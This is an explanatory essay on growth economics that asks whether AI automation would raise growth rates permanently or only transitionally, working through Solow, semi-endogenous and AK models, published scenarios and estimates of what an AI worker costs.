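# Sustained and transitional high economic growth from automation

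## Growth rates, income levels and the parts of a growth model

Economic growth is an increase in the amount an economy produces. Statisticians usually measure it by gross domestic product (GDP), the value of the goods and services a country produces in a year, adjusted for inflation. In the United States, output per person has grown by about 2 percent a year for a century and a half. If machines take over much of the work people do now, growth could be several times faster, and it would matter a great deal whether it stayed that fast.

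Two hypothetical economies, A and B, start with the same output and both grow 15 percent this year. A keeps growing at that rate indefinitely, while B's growth rate falls in a straight line to 2 percent over fifteen years and stays there. This year's statistics are identical for both. After fifteen years, A's output is 8.1 times its starting level and B's is about 3.6 times. After fifty years, A's is more than 1,000 times its starting level and B's about 7 times, which is still well above the 2.7 times that steady 2 percent growth would have produced.

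### Compound growth and the logarithmic scale

The two paths diverge so much because growth compounds, with each year's percentage also applying to earlier years' growth. If output multiplies by M over T years, the average yearly growth rate is M^(1/T) − 1. The table gives this rate for four values of M and three of T.

| Output multiplies by | Over 5 years | Over 15 years | Over 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
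| 2 | 14.9% a year | 4.7% a year | 2.3% a year |
| 3 | 24.6% | 7.6% | 3.7% |
| 5 | 38.0% | 11.3% | 5.5% |
| 10 | 58.5% | 16.6% | 8.0% |

A tenfold rise over fifteen years thus requires a growth rate only three and a half times that of a doubling over the same period. The time span matters as much as the multiple, since even doubling in five years requires growth of almost 15 percent a year.

Something that doubles every T years grows at about 70/T percent a year, a rule of thumb that Jones (2023) applies to computer chips in *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth*. At 2 percent growth, output doubles every 35 years. The rule gives a continuously compounded rate, which falls further below the year-on-year rate as growth gets faster. For something that doubles every two years, the rule gives 35 percent, but the year-on-year increase is 41 percent.

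Economists plot output on a logarithmic scale to make growth rates visible. On an ordinary axis, constant growth produces a curve that keeps getting steeper, which is easy to mistake for a rising growth rate. On a logarithmic axis, equal distances stand for equal multiples, so the step from 2,000 to 4,000 dollars is as tall as the step from 32,000 to 64,000. The slope of the line is the growth rate, so constant growth gives a straight line, and the line steepens only when the growth rate rises. Economy A would appear as a steep straight line. Economy B's line would start alongside it, flatten over fifteen years, and continue at a slope of 2 percent, well above the line B would have followed without its surge.

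Neither economy is growing fast enough to meet the usual definition of explosive growth. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defined it as growth of more than 30 percent a year in gross world product, the combined output of all countries. That is about ten times the recent rate, and it would double world output in under three years. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, made the definition more exact by requiring world output in a year to exceed 130 percent of its highest level in any earlier year. This excludes recoveries from disasters. If world output fell from 100 to 70 and then rose to 95 the next year, it would have grown 36 percent that year without meeting the definition. The definition doesn't require the growth to last, and one of Erdil and Besiroglu's arguments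 for explosive growth concerns a surge that may be temporary. An explosive year could therefore occur on a path like A's or B's.

### Capital, labour and productivity

To work out whether growth will last, one has to know where output comes from. A production function is a rule that gives an economy's output for any combination of inputs. The inputs are usually capital (K), meaning machines, buildings, computers and the like, and labour (L), the work people do. Productivity (A) stands for how much the economy gets out of given amounts of both. A common form is the Cobb-Douglas function:

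Y = A K^α L^(1−α)

Here Y is output and α, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight of capital. In competitive markets α equals the share of income that goes to the owners of capital. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) reports that this share averaged 0.35 for American private business between 1950 and 2023, which leaves 0.65 for labour.

The standard model of growth goes back to Solow's *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth* (1956). It assumes constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling both capital and labour doubles output. Solow noted that this amounts to assuming that no scarce resource such as land limits production. With α at 0.35, doubling capital alone raises output by only 27 percent, quadrupling it raises output by 62 percent, and doubling output takes slightly less than eight times the capital. Each added machine contributes less than the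 one before, which economists call diminishing returns. This happens because, as Davidson points out, if machines keep arriving while the number of workers stays the same, all the workers will eventually be busy running the machines they already have.

People save and invest a fraction s of output, and a fraction δ of the capital stock is lost to depreciation each year, so the stock changes by sY − δK. Suppose output is 100 and capital is 300. This is about the American ratio in *The Facts of Economic Growth* (Jones 2015), which counts public capital and housing. Suppose also, for illustration, that people save 21 percent of output and 5 percent of capital wears out each year. Saving is then 21 and depreciation is 15, so the capital stock grows by 6, or 2 percent.

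Whether growth lasts depends on productivity. If productivity and labour are both constant, 2 percent more capital yields only 0.7 percent more output (0.35 times 2). Depreciation rises in step with capital, while saving rises only in step with output, so depreciation catches up with saving. When capital reaches 4.2 times output, replacing worn-out machines uses up all the saving and growth stops. If productivity instead rises 1.3 percent a year, output grows by 0.7 plus 1.3, or 2 percent. Capital and output then grow at the same rate, and can do so indefinitely. The economy is on a balanced growth path, where output grows at a constant rate.

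So capital accumulation adds to growth, but in this model it cannot sustain growth by itself. Solow explained in his Nobel lecture, *Growth Theory and After* (1987), that an economy that permanently saves more will grow faster for a while until it reaches a higher level of output, but will not grow faster permanently. Economists say that higher saving has a level effect but no growth effect.

The American record fits this account well. Output per hour in private business grew 2.5 percent a year from 1948 to 2013. Jones (2015) attributes 0.1 percentage points of that to the rise of capital relative to output, 0.3 to changes in the education and make-up of the workforce, and 2.0 to productivity. This method counts the extra capital that productivity growth makes possible as part of productivity's contribution. Productivity here is also a residual, the growth left over after subtracting the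 contribution of measured inputs, so a large figure partly reflects how much economists cannot explain.

Still, there is good reason to think productivity can keep rising where growth from capital alone would stall, because much of productivity consists of ideas, and people can use an idea without using it up. A million workers need a million computers, but a single idea, such as harnessing electricity, can help any number of workers at once. Jones takes this contrast from the economist Paul Romer and builds on it a theory in which long-run growth depends on how many people are looking for ideas.

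### Tasks, and what automation means

A production function with a single quantity of labour does not show which parts of the work people do and which parts machines do. Economists therefore study automation with task models, in which output requires many different tasks, each performed by either people or machines. In a simple version by Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), one unit of labour produces one unit of a task until the task is automated, after which one unit of capital can produce it instead. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) places tasks on a line from 0 to 1, with a threshold that determines which tasks capital can perform, and treats automation as a shift of that threshold. In task models generally, automation means that capital takes over a task from labour, which is also how Acemoglu and Restrepo use the word in *Automation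 and New Tasks* (2019).

In Jones and Tonetti's version, firms automate a task when a machine becomes the cheaper way to do it. Suppose a worker who costs 20 dollars an hour sorts 5 parcels an hour, so each parcel costs 4 dollars. A machine that rents for 40 dollars an hour and sorts 8 parcels an hour is too expensive, at 5 dollars a parcel. Once the machine can sort 10 an hour, the costs are equal, and any further improvement leads the firm to automate the task. The switch itself gains almost nothing, because both methods cost the same at that point. The gain comes later, as the machine keeps improving. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. Meanwhile, the workers move to other tasks. If 100 workers cover ten tasks and machines take over five of them, each remaining task has 20 workers instead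 of 10.

How much any of this adds to total output depends on how well more of one task makes up for less of another. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures this. Imagine an economy that only puts up buildings, with two equally important tasks, drawing plans and doing the construction. If D is the amount of drawing and C the amount of construction, output is

Y = [½ D^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ C^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

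and in the special case where σ is exactly 1 this becomes the square root of D times C. Let D, C and output all start at 1. Machines then take over the drawing and produce far more of it, while construction stays as it was. The table gives the resulting output.

| σ | 10 times the drawing | 1,000 times the drawing | Unlimited drawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.34 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
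| 1 | 3.16 | 31.6 | no limit |
| 2 | 4.33 | 266 | no limit |

When σ is below 1, the tasks are complements. At a σ of 0.5, even infinitely many plans can at most double output, because someone still has to build what is planned. Tasks that limit the total in this way, like construction here, are weak links. When σ is above 1, the tasks are substitutes, and abundance in one can largely make up for scarcity in the other. The parameter σ describes the relation between different tasks. Within one task, people and machines may be perfect substitutes, as with the parcels, even though sorting parcels is no substitute for delivering them.

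Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3. Their evidence is indirect, because most studies measure how easily capital as a whole replaces labour as a whole. The studies they cite put that figure between 0.3 and 0.7, and since it includes the effect of firms automating more tasks, it should be an upper bound on σ. They also note that the share of income going to computers and related technology peaked at 4.3 percent around 2000 and has since dropped to 3.0 percent, even though the number of transistors on a chip has risen about 50-million-fold since the 1970s. If σ were above 1, the share should have grown as computing became cheaper. This evidence seems fairly persuasive for past machines, but its implications for machines that can do nearly everything people do are less clear. The central question for Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, is whether AI will make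 capital a close enough substitute for labour to drive growth on its own.

### 150 years at 2 percent

Any account of automation and growth has to be consistent with the steady growth of American GDP per person since 1870. In constant prices, it rose from around 3,000 dollars in 1870 to more than 50,000 in 2014. Jones (2015) puts the increase at nearly 17-fold, or 2 percent a year, and on a logarithmic scale the path is close to a straight line. The Great Depression cut income per person by almost 20 percent in four years, but by 1939 the economy was passing its earlier peak. Growth rates varied little considering how much technology changed, averaging 1.76 percent a year from 1870 to 1929, 2.50 percent from 1950 to 1973, and 1.82 percent from 1973 to 1995.

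Electric light and power, the internal combustion engine, semiconductors and the internet all arrived during those years and automated work, but none raised the long-run growth rate. A desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but as Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, nobody is 100 million times more productive. A post on the blog Conversable Economist, *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), asks whether anyone who knew in 1970 how cheap computing would become would have predicted another half-century of 2 percent growth.

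Automation may still have contributed a lot to growth. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950, productivity growth in American private business up to 2023 would have been 87 percent lower. The figure is rough because they dated the automation of tasks by querying an AI research tool, but the direction is plausible. Jones's 2023 paper suggests that such a large contribution might not have raised trend growth because growth would have slowed without a major new technology every few decades. If so, AI could be the next such technology, and growth would continue at 2 percent for a while longer.

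This steady growth is also fairly recent. Jones (2015) reports that income per person in Western Europe and the United States combined grew about 0.15 percent a year from 1500 to 1820, 1.24 percent from 1820 to 1900, and 1.94 percent from 1900 to 2006. The growth rate has already risen more than tenfold, though over centuries, and Davidson concludes that little more than a century of steady growth is too short a record to rule out another increase.

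## Level effects, growth effects and the transition between them

When an economy's growth picks up, it may have moved onto a steeper growth path, or it may be climbing to a higher path with the same slope. Lucas (1988), in *On the Mechanics of Economic Development*, distinguishes these cases as growth effects and level effects. A growth effect changes the growth rate along the balanced growth path, which is the path's slope on a logarithmic chart. A level effect raises or lowers the path without changing that slope, so the new path runs parallel to the old one.

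An economy cannot jump from one growth path to a higher one, because people need time to build machines, train workers and reorganise firms. During the transition, output grows faster than it does on either path, because it is catching up to the higher path on top of its usual growth. This temporary increase in growth, called transitional growth, occurs while a level effect is under way. Suppose a country removes an inefficiency that lowers its output by 5 percent, which Lucas considered an enormous loss. If the gain arrives over ten years, growth is about half a percentage point higher during those years and then returns to its old rate.

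This arithmetic made Lucas uneasy about crediting several episodes of fast growth in poor countries to the removal of trade barriers, as other economists had. He accepted their facts, but in the standard model freer trade has only a level effect, so it should not produce growth that is both fast and lasting. The same reasoning explained why centrally planned economies had grown about as fast as market economies despite their waste, since waste lowers an economy's level of output but not its long-run growth rate.

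### A higher saving rate, step by step

The Solow model, in which higher saving has only a level effect, shows how the extra growth fades. It is convenient to let productivity multiply labour, which only changes the units of A:

Y = K^α (A L)^(1−α)

Labour grows at rate n, productivity grows at rate g, and capital wears out at rate δ. On the balanced growth path, output and the capital stock, K, both grow at n + g. This requires investment of (n + g + δ)K every year, enough to replace worn-out machines and equip a growing and more productive workforce. If n is 1 percent, g is 2 percent and δ is 5 percent, the economy must invest 8 percent of its capital stock each year.

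Suppose an economy has an α of one third and has always saved 12 percent of its output. Its capital is 1.5 times its output. If output is 100, capital is 150 and investment is 12. Replacing worn-out capital takes 7.5 of that investment, and the remaining 4.5 makes the capital stock grow by 3 percent, the same rate as output.

One year people double their saving rate to 24 percent and keep it there. Investment is now 24 and replacement still takes 7.5, so capital grows by 11 percent. Output growth is one third of that plus two thirds of the 3 percent growth in effective labour. It therefore rises at once to 5.7 percent, almost double its previous rate.

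From then on, diminishing returns bring the growth rate back down. After thirteen years, capital is 2.25 times output and growing by 5.7 percent a year, while output is growing by 3.9 percent. Once capital reaches 3 times output, investing 24 percent of output is just enough to keep that ratio constant. Output then grows by 3 percent a year again, but on a path about 1.4 times as high as the old one.

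In Lucas's version of the model, people choose how much to save. More patient people save more, but long-run growth depends only on technical progress and labour's share of income. Lucas pointed out that the standard model therefore implies that tax rules favouring saving have no lasting effect on growth, although many people argued at the time that the effect would be large and lasting.

### How large and how slow a level effect can be

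Let x stand for the ratio of capital to output. In the Solow model it changes according to

dx/dt = (1−α) [s − (n + g + δ) x]

The ratio stops changing when x equals s/(n + g + δ). Until then, the remaining gap closes at a rate of (1−α)(n + g + δ) a year, which economists call the speed of convergence. The half-life, the time needed to close half the gap, is 0.69 divided by that speed. With n + g + δ at 8 percent and α at one third, the speed is 5.3 percent a year and the half-life is 13 years. With α at 0.9, the speed is 0.8 percent a year and the half-life is about 87 years.

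The size of the effect also depends on α. Along the balanced growth path, output is proportional to s^(α/(1−α)), so doubling the saving rate multiplies long-run output by 2^(α/(1−α)). Output ends up about 1.4 times as high as it would have been if α is one third, and 512 times as high if α is 0.9, because the exponent is then 9. The table shows both economies after their saving rates double.

| Years since saving doubled | Growth, α = 1/3 | Output relative to old path | Growth, α = 0.9 | Output relative to old path |
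|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.7% a year | 1.00 | 10.2% a year | 1.00 |
| 10 | 4.1% | 1.19 | 9.2% | 1.95 |
| 25 | 3.4% | 1.32 | 8.0% | 4.5 |
| 50 | 3.1% | 1.39 | 6.6% | 13 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 1.41 | 5.1% | 52 |
| Long run | 3.0% | 1.41 | 3.0% | 512 |

Both columns of growth rates show level effects, and both economies end up growing at 3 percent. But the economy with an α of 0.9 still grows at 5.1 percent after a century, so a level effect can be large and last a long time. A high α makes the effect larger and slower because returns diminish more gradually, so more of each gain goes on to produce further gains. If α were exactly 1, returns to capital would not diminish and the extra growth would never fade.

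An α of 0.9 is far above any historical value, but automation could produce it. In a model by Trammell and Korinek in which machines can do all the work and natural resources earn 5 percent of income, capital's share rises from 33 to 95 percent. Other things equal, the half-life would then be about 173 years.

Economists have long disagreed about how slow the transition is with ordinary values of α. In an influential 1963 calculation, recounted in King and Rebelo (1989), *Transitional Dynamics and Economic Growth in the Neoclassical Model*, Ryuzo Sato found that the economy would need 30 years to complete half of its adjustment to a new saving rate and 100 years to complete 90 percent. Sato left out depreciation. With labour growing at 1.5 percent, productivity at 2 percent and α at one third, the formula gives a speed of 2.3 percent a year and reproduces his 30 years. If capital also wears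 out at 10 percent a year, and people save a fixed share of output before subtracting depreciation, half of the adjustment takes less than eight years. It takes about eleven years in Lucas's version of the model, fitted to American data for 1909 to 1957.

King and Rebelo also objected that explaining much of past growth by capital accumulation alone implies far higher returns on capital than investors actually earned. American output per person rose about sevenfold in a century. If this had happened because the country started out with too little capital, its initial output would have been a seventh of its long-run level. With α at one third, its capital would then have been only 1/343 of its long-run level, and the return on an extra machine, before depreciation, would have been 49 times the normal one. King and Rebelo calculated that even if the shortage of capital explained only half of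 the growth, investors would have earned about 40 percent a year at the start. When they applied the model to Japan's recovery after the Second World War, it implied a return of around 500 percent in 1950.

This seems a strong argument that past surges of growth had other causes, but it is much weaker for a heavily automated economy. With α at 0.9, the same sevenfold gap in output implies a return only about a quarter above normal, so capital accumulation could drive a very large transition without implausibly high returns.

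### More research when ideas get harder to find

The Solow model takes productivity growth as given. Since much of productivity consists of ideas, an obvious way to get a growth effect would be to put more people to work on finding them. Whether this succeeds depends on how existing ideas affect the search for new ones. Jones (1998), in *Growth*, compares models that differ on this point. In each of them, researchers add to the stock of ideas A at the rate

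dA/dt = θ R A^φ

where R is the number of researchers, θ is a constant, and φ describes how past discoveries affect present research. Dividing by A gives the growth rate of ideas, θR/A^(1−φ).

Paul Romer's 1990 model sets φ to exactly 1. The growth rate of ideas is then θR, so a thousand researchers produce the same percentage improvement every year, however much people already know. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate permanently, so research has a growth effect.

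Jones's own 1995 model assumes φ is less than 1, so each percentage improvement takes more research than the one before. If the number of researchers doubles, the growth rate of ideas also doubles at first, but the faster rise in A makes further improvements harder to find. The growth rate gradually returns to where it was, while the stock of ideas stays permanently larger than it would otherwise have been. A permanent increase in research effort therefore has only a level effect.

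Growth can continue in this model only if the number of researchers keeps growing. A country can raise the share of its people who do research for a while, but the share cannot exceed 100 percent, so in the long run the number of researchers grows no faster than the population. If population grows at rate n, ideas grow at n/(1−φ). Economists call such models semi-endogenous because growth comes from research, but its long-run rate depends on population growth and not on the share of people who do research.

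*The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones 2021) uses the parameter β, equal to 1 − φ, to measure how quickly ideas get harder to find. It plays much the same role as 1 − α in the Solow model. Suppose the stock of ideas is growing by 1 percent a year when the number of researchers suddenly doubles, raising the growth rate of ideas to 2 percent. The years in the table are Jones's, and the gains follow from the model, in which the stock of ideas ends up 2^(1/β) times as large as it would otherwise have been.

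| β | Years until growth falls to 1.5% | Eventual gain in the stock of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 203 | 32-fold |
| 1 | 41 | 2-fold |
| 3 | 14 | 1.26-fold |
| 5 | 8 | 1.15-fold |

The evidence favours values of β above zero. Jones summarises a 2020 study in which Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb compared research effort with its results in many fields. The number of transistors on a chip grew at a steady 35 percent a year for decades, but by the end this took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. In Romer's model, that increase in researchers would have made growth 18 times as fast. The estimates of β are 0.2 for chips, about 3 for the American economy as a whole, and 6 or 7 for corn and soybeans. So the level effect of extra research could last more than a century in one industry and a decade in another.

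Several economists tried to restore the growth effect in the late 1990s. In their models a larger population also makes more kinds of products, so the number of researchers per product stays the same as the population grows, and the share of people in research once again determines the long-run growth rate. Jones showed that this requires the number of products to rise exactly in proportion to the population. If it rises more slowly, growth speeds up as the population grows, which did not happen in the twentieth century. If it rises faster, research per product falls and long-run growth depends on population growth alone. The theory also requires β to be zero within each product line, and later estimates for individual crops and technologies are evidence against that.

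Education raises a similar problem. Lucas's model assumes that what people learn in a year of schooling is proportional to what they already know, so a society that devotes more time to learning can grow faster indefinitely. Jones objects that a child whose parents have twice as much education would then learn twice as much per hour, and sees essentially no evidence for this. If learning rises less than proportionally with existing knowledge, more schooling has only a level effect.

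The semi-endogenous model therefore looks like the better guide, though not a certain one. Erdil and Besiroglu reach a similar judgement from a longer span of history. They note that semi-endogenous theory fits both the acceleration of growth before the twentieth century and the lack of acceleration since, but that good evidence for choosing between growth theories is hard to find.

### How much of American growth was transitional

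On a balanced growth path, years of schooling and the share of people doing research are constant. In the United States both rose during the twentieth century, while growth held steady at 2 percent a year. If each increase had a level effect, some of that growth was transitional. Jones has tried to measure how much, and the table gives the estimates from the 2021 paper for growth in GDP per person since 1950.

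| Source of growth | Percentage points a year | Share of growth | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| More education | 0.5 | 25% | People cannot spend more than their whole lives in school |
| More people in paid work | 0.2 | 10% | At most, everyone works |
| Better use of workers and capital | 0.3 | 15% | Gains end once nothing is in the wrong place |
| Larger share of workers in research | 0.7 | 35% | At most, everyone does research |
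| Population growth | 0.3 | 15% | None while the population grows |

Only the last source can continue indefinitely in the semi-endogenous model. The others account for more than 80 percent of growth, and Jones calls them "inherently transitory". Once they run out, income per person would grow by 0.3 percent a year instead of 2 percent. (The text of the paper credits research with perhaps 45 percent of growth, but its own figures give about a third.)

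Transitional growth can be steady, even though in the Solow example it began to fade immediately. *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas* (Jones 2002) explains this by distinguishing a balanced growth path from a constant growth path, on which growth is steady but cannot stay so forever. Suppose that the saving rate, instead of doubling once, starts at 12 percent of output and grows at a rate of 2 percent a year. Each increase has a level effect, which raises growth only temporarily, but the next increase comes before that extra growth has faded. With α at one third, output could grow about one percentage point a year faster than its long-run rate for a little over a century, until people were saving everything they produced. Education and research seem to have worked in this way. Between 1950 and 1993, the share of workers doing research in five leading economies more than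 quadrupled, and the average schooling of American adults rose from about 8.5 to 12.5 years.

The figures differ greatly in reliability, and the one for education is the most reliable. Schooling rose by slightly less than a year per decade over the twentieth century, and studies of wages find that each year raises a worker's output by 5 to 7 percent. The gain from better use of workers rests mainly on estimates of how much declining discrimination against women and Black Americans raised output, and Jones calls it uncertain. The split between research and population growth depends on γ, the percentage by which ideas increase in the long run when the number of researchers rises by 1 percent. Jones sets γ at one third and assumes that the labour force grows by 1 percent a year, so population growth contributes 0.3 points. He attributes the rest of the contribution from ideas to research.

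Other plausible values of γ don't change the conclusion much. *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth* (2014) puts it at 0.38 by dividing productivity growth of 1.61 percent a year by growth in research of 4.2 percent. In the 2002 paper, Jones tried values from 0.05 to 0.33, and the share of growth that could continue ranged from 3 to 20 percent. Even if a quarter of growth had causes outside the model, at least 60 percent would still have been transitional.

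A more serious doubt is that the data may not measure research accurately. Official statistics count less than 1 percent of workers as researchers and leave out much of the work of starting firms and designing products. Research has also become more formal, so some of the measured increase may be work that people already did under another name. If the true share of research didn't rise, the largest item in the table would have no basis. The accounting also assumes that research has only a level effect. In Romer's model the same increases would have had a growth effect, so growth should have sped up as research expanded, but it did not.

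Some of the temporary sources already appear to be running out. Young Americans now get no more schooling than those born in the 1970s did. Research employment in the United States grew by 3.4 percent a year from 1981 to 2003 and by 2.1 percent a year from 2003 to 2018, although the slowdown is slight when China and Russia are included. An early version of the 2002 paper was titled "The Upcoming Slowdown in U.S. Economic Growth", and Jones later noted that growth had been slower since about 2003.

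New level effects could replace old ones. As China, India and other countries grow richer, the world's research workforce might become three to seven times as large, and Jones calculates that this would eventually multiply income by 1.4 to 1.9. If half of the effect came within a century, it would add 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points to annual growth, and machines that do research could add much more.

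### What "sustained" means

If most of seven decades of steady American growth was transitional, duration alone can't show whether growth is sustained. We can also test how growth responds once the saving rate, the share of people in research and the share of tasks that machines perform all stop changing. Growth is sustained at a higher rate if it then settles above its old rate, and transitional if it drifts back. By this test, doubling the number of researchers produces sustained high growth in Romer's model. Doubling the saving rate in the economy with an α of 0.9 produces only transitional high growth, even though growth is still well above normal a century later.

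The difference matters more over longer periods. After ten years, the economy with an α of 0.9 has 1.95 times the output it would have had without the change. An economy that also starts at 10.2 percent growth but keeps growing at that rate has 2.05 times, a hardly noticeable difference. After fifty years the multiples are 13 and 37, and after a hundred years they are 52 and more than 1,300. Someone planning a decade ahead could reasonably ignore the distinction, but it matters when deciding whether a pension system can fund itself for fifty years.

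For the same reason, the growth that Jones's accounting calls "transitory" could continue for a long time. About 0.75 percent of American workers did research in 1993. In Jones's simple model, with γ at one third, long-run income is highest when 25 percent of workers do research, because beyond that point, having fewer people making goods lowers income more than the extra ideas raise it. If the research share grew by 2 percent of its current level each year, as the accounting assumes for the post-war period, it would take about 175 years to reach 25 percent.

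The part of growth that Jones treats as permanent continues only if the population keeps growing, and fertility in the high-income countries as a group is already too low for that without immigration. If the number of researchers shrinks at a steady rate, the stock of ideas in the model approaches a fixed limit and growth in income per person stops. Any claim that growth is sustained therefore assumes that something else will keep growing, either the number of people or, in an automated economy, the number of machines that can do their work.

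## When automation raises the growth rate permanently

Capital accumulation has diminishing returns because machines multiply faster than the people who work with them. If machines could also do the people's work, every input to production could grow as fast as output, and returns would no longer diminish. The argument that automation could permanently raise the growth rate rests on this possibility and has four premises: machines can do every task that production requires, machines can build more machines, no input in fixed supply limits output, and people reinvest enough of the output.

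### How output becomes proportional to capital

Suppose one unit of capital can do the work of one unit of labour in every task. Output then depends only on the sum of the two:

Y = A(K + L)

The number of workers changes slowly while the number of machines grows, so labour soon becomes a negligible part of the sum and output is simply

Y = AK

Doubling the capital stock now doubles output, however large the stock already is. A is the yearly output of one unit of capital, so if A is 0.5, a million dollars' worth of machines produces half a million dollars of output a year. When all output consists of machines, A is also the number of machines that one machine can build in a year, which is how Trammell and Korinek explain it.

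People invest a share s of output, so they add sAK to the capital stock each year, and δK wears out. Dividing the difference by K gives the growth rate:

growth = sA − δ

The formula no longer includes the capital stock, K. Unlike in the Solow model, output per unit of capital stays constant as capital accumulates, so growth doesn't fade and a higher saving rate permanently raises the growth rate.

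Permanent growth under this formula can still be slow. With the figures from the first section's American example, an automated economy would have an A of one third and would grow at 0.21/3 − 0.05, or 2 percent a year. It could sustain this rate without any new ideas, but growth would not noticeably accelerate. Faster growth requires automated capital to produce more per dollar than today's capital does, or people to save more.

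Nobody knows what A would be. In *Catch-up growth after AI*, a technical note published by the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, Latham-Proença (2026) says there is no credible estimate of A for a capital stock that includes robots, data centres, power systems, factories, mines and the machinery to reproduce them all.

Constant growth also requires returns to capital to be exactly constant. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* traces several projections of very fast growth to this assumption. If returns diminish even slightly, growth eventually fades, and if A keeps rising because technology improves, growth keeps accelerating. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, argues that steady growth appears in models of this kind only when economists assume it. A permanent step change is therefore a special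 case between a long surge and an acceleration, though it may approximate either well for several decades.

### A scenario with 18 percent growth

The best-known figure for a step change comes from *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do everything people can. Korinek and Suh divide work into very small tasks and rank them by how much computation a machine needs to do each one. Machines can do every task below a threshold that rises exponentially, as computing power has. There may be a hardest task, because the human brain has a finite capacity, and once the threshold passes that task, machines can do everything. This happens after 20 years in one simulation and after 5 years in another, the two ends of the range that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton gave in 2023 for the arrival of AGI.

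Growth then settles at 18 percent a year. In their model people choose how much to save, and the long-run growth rate is

growth = (A − ρ − δ)/η

Here ρ is time preference, the yearly rate at which people discount their future wellbeing, and η is the curvature of utility, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Korinek and Suh set A at 0.5, ρ at 0.04, δ at 0.10 and η at 2. The numerator is then 0.36, and dividing it by η gives a growth rate of 18 percent a year. To grow this fast while 10 percent of its capital wears out each year, the economy has to invest the equivalent of 28 percent of its capital stock annually. Since a unit of capital produces half a unit of output a year, this takes 56 percent of output.

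The table shows how the result moves when one input changes and the others stay as they are.

| Change | Growth | Share of output invested |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% a year | 56% |
| A = 0.3 | 8% | 60% |
| A = 1 | 43% | 53% |
| η = 1 | 36% | 92% |
| η = 4 | 9% | 38% |
| δ = 0.05 | 20.5% | 51% |
| δ = 0.20 | 13% | 66% |
| ρ = 0.02 | 19% | 58% |
| ρ = 0.08 | 16% | 52% |

Machine productivity and the curvature of utility matter most and are the hardest to estimate. Latham-Proença uses 18 percent growth as a benchmark for full automation in his model, but does not regard it as an empirical estimate or a precise forecast. He notes that other combinations of parameters would produce the same figure. With a 25 percent investment share and 5 percent depreciation, for example, machine productivity (A) would have to be 0.92.

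The investment share is the weak point in Korinek and Suh's scenario. If people invested only 21 percent of output, the economy would grow by 0.5 percent a year, more slowly than rich countries do now. Nearly all of the acceleration therefore comes from people deciding to invest more than half of what they produce, rather than from full automation itself.

People would have a strong reason to save more, because capital in this economy earns 40 percent a year after depreciation. Cutting consumption from 79 to 44 percent of output would be painful at first, but with output growing at 18 percent, they would be consuming more within four years than they otherwise would have. Automation would also change who receives income. Trammell and Korinek point out that people who live mainly off capital tend to save more than people who live off wages, so this change would push saving up. But saving could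 fall if retirees who are spending their wealth hold most of the capital.

A middle case, with a saving rate of 40 percent, seems the most reasonable guess. Erdil and Besiroglu mention that East Asian countries have reached this rate, and with Korinek and Suh's other figures it would give growth of 10 percent a year. Saving therefore mainly affects how fast the economy would grow. It could keep growth from being permanent only if η kept rising as people got richer, so that they lost interest in consuming more.

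Korinek and Suh also consider a case in which machines never do every task, because tasks have no upper limit of difficulty and some always remain for people. Growth then depends on how quickly machines take over the remaining tasks. With σ at 0.5 and enough capital available, output grows at twice that rate. If machines take over 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year, output grows by 2 percent a year, and if they take over 3 percent, it grows by 6 percent. A permanently faster pace of automation could therefore raise growth permanently, even if automation is never complete. If automation stalled, the remaining tasks would become weak links and the gain would be a level effect.

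Another possibility is that new tasks keep appearing for people to do. Trammell and Korinek reply that people have a limited set of mental and physical abilities, so machines that matched all of them could do the new tasks too. This seems right about ability, but it doesn't cover jobs that a society chooses to reserve for people, such as Korinek and Suh's examples of priests and judges.

### What an AI worker may cost

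Erdil and Besiroglu approach the question from the price of the machines. In their model, output requires labour with a weight of 0.7 and capital with a weight of 0.3, and technology never improves. AI workers count as labour, and people can invest in them just as they invest in other capital. If an AI worker costs c dollars, growth exceeds 30 percent a year when

c ≤ s^(10/7) × 150,000

The exponent is 1 divided by labour's weight. For other costs c, the model implies a growth rate of 0.3 × s × (150,000/c)^0.7 before depreciation.

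To estimate c, Erdil and Besiroglu assume that the human brain performs 10^15 operations a second and that AI software is as efficient as the brain. At 2023 hardware prices, this makes c 15,000 dollars per worker. That is one tenth of 150,000, so s^(10/7) must be at least 0.1, which requires a saving rate of at least 20 percent. Western countries have often saved that much.

The 15,000 dollars looks more like the cost of a year's work than the price of a worker. Erdil and Besiroglu assume that an H100 costs 30,000 dollars, uses another 30,000 dollars of electricity over three years, and supplies about 1.6 times the computation of a brain. An AI worker that lasts three years would then cost about 37,500 dollars, and the saving rate would have to be 38 percent. This correction doesn't matter much, because they also report that the price of computation was halving every two and a half years,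 which would bring 37,500 dollars down to 15,000 in a little over three years.

Two other uncertainties are larger. The first is how much computation the brain performs. If it performs 10^16 operations a second, at the high end of the estimates, an AI worker costs 150,000 dollars and people would have to save their entire income. The second is the cost of robots, since many jobs require manual work. Erdil and Besiroglu leave robots out of the calculation, although they mention that an industrial robot for a job such as spot welding cost about 100,000 dollars. The table shows their model's results at different costs, ignoring depreciation.

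| Cost of an AI worker | Growth if people save 20% | Growth if people save 40% | Saving rate needed for 30% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 dollars | 65% a year | 130% a year | 9% |
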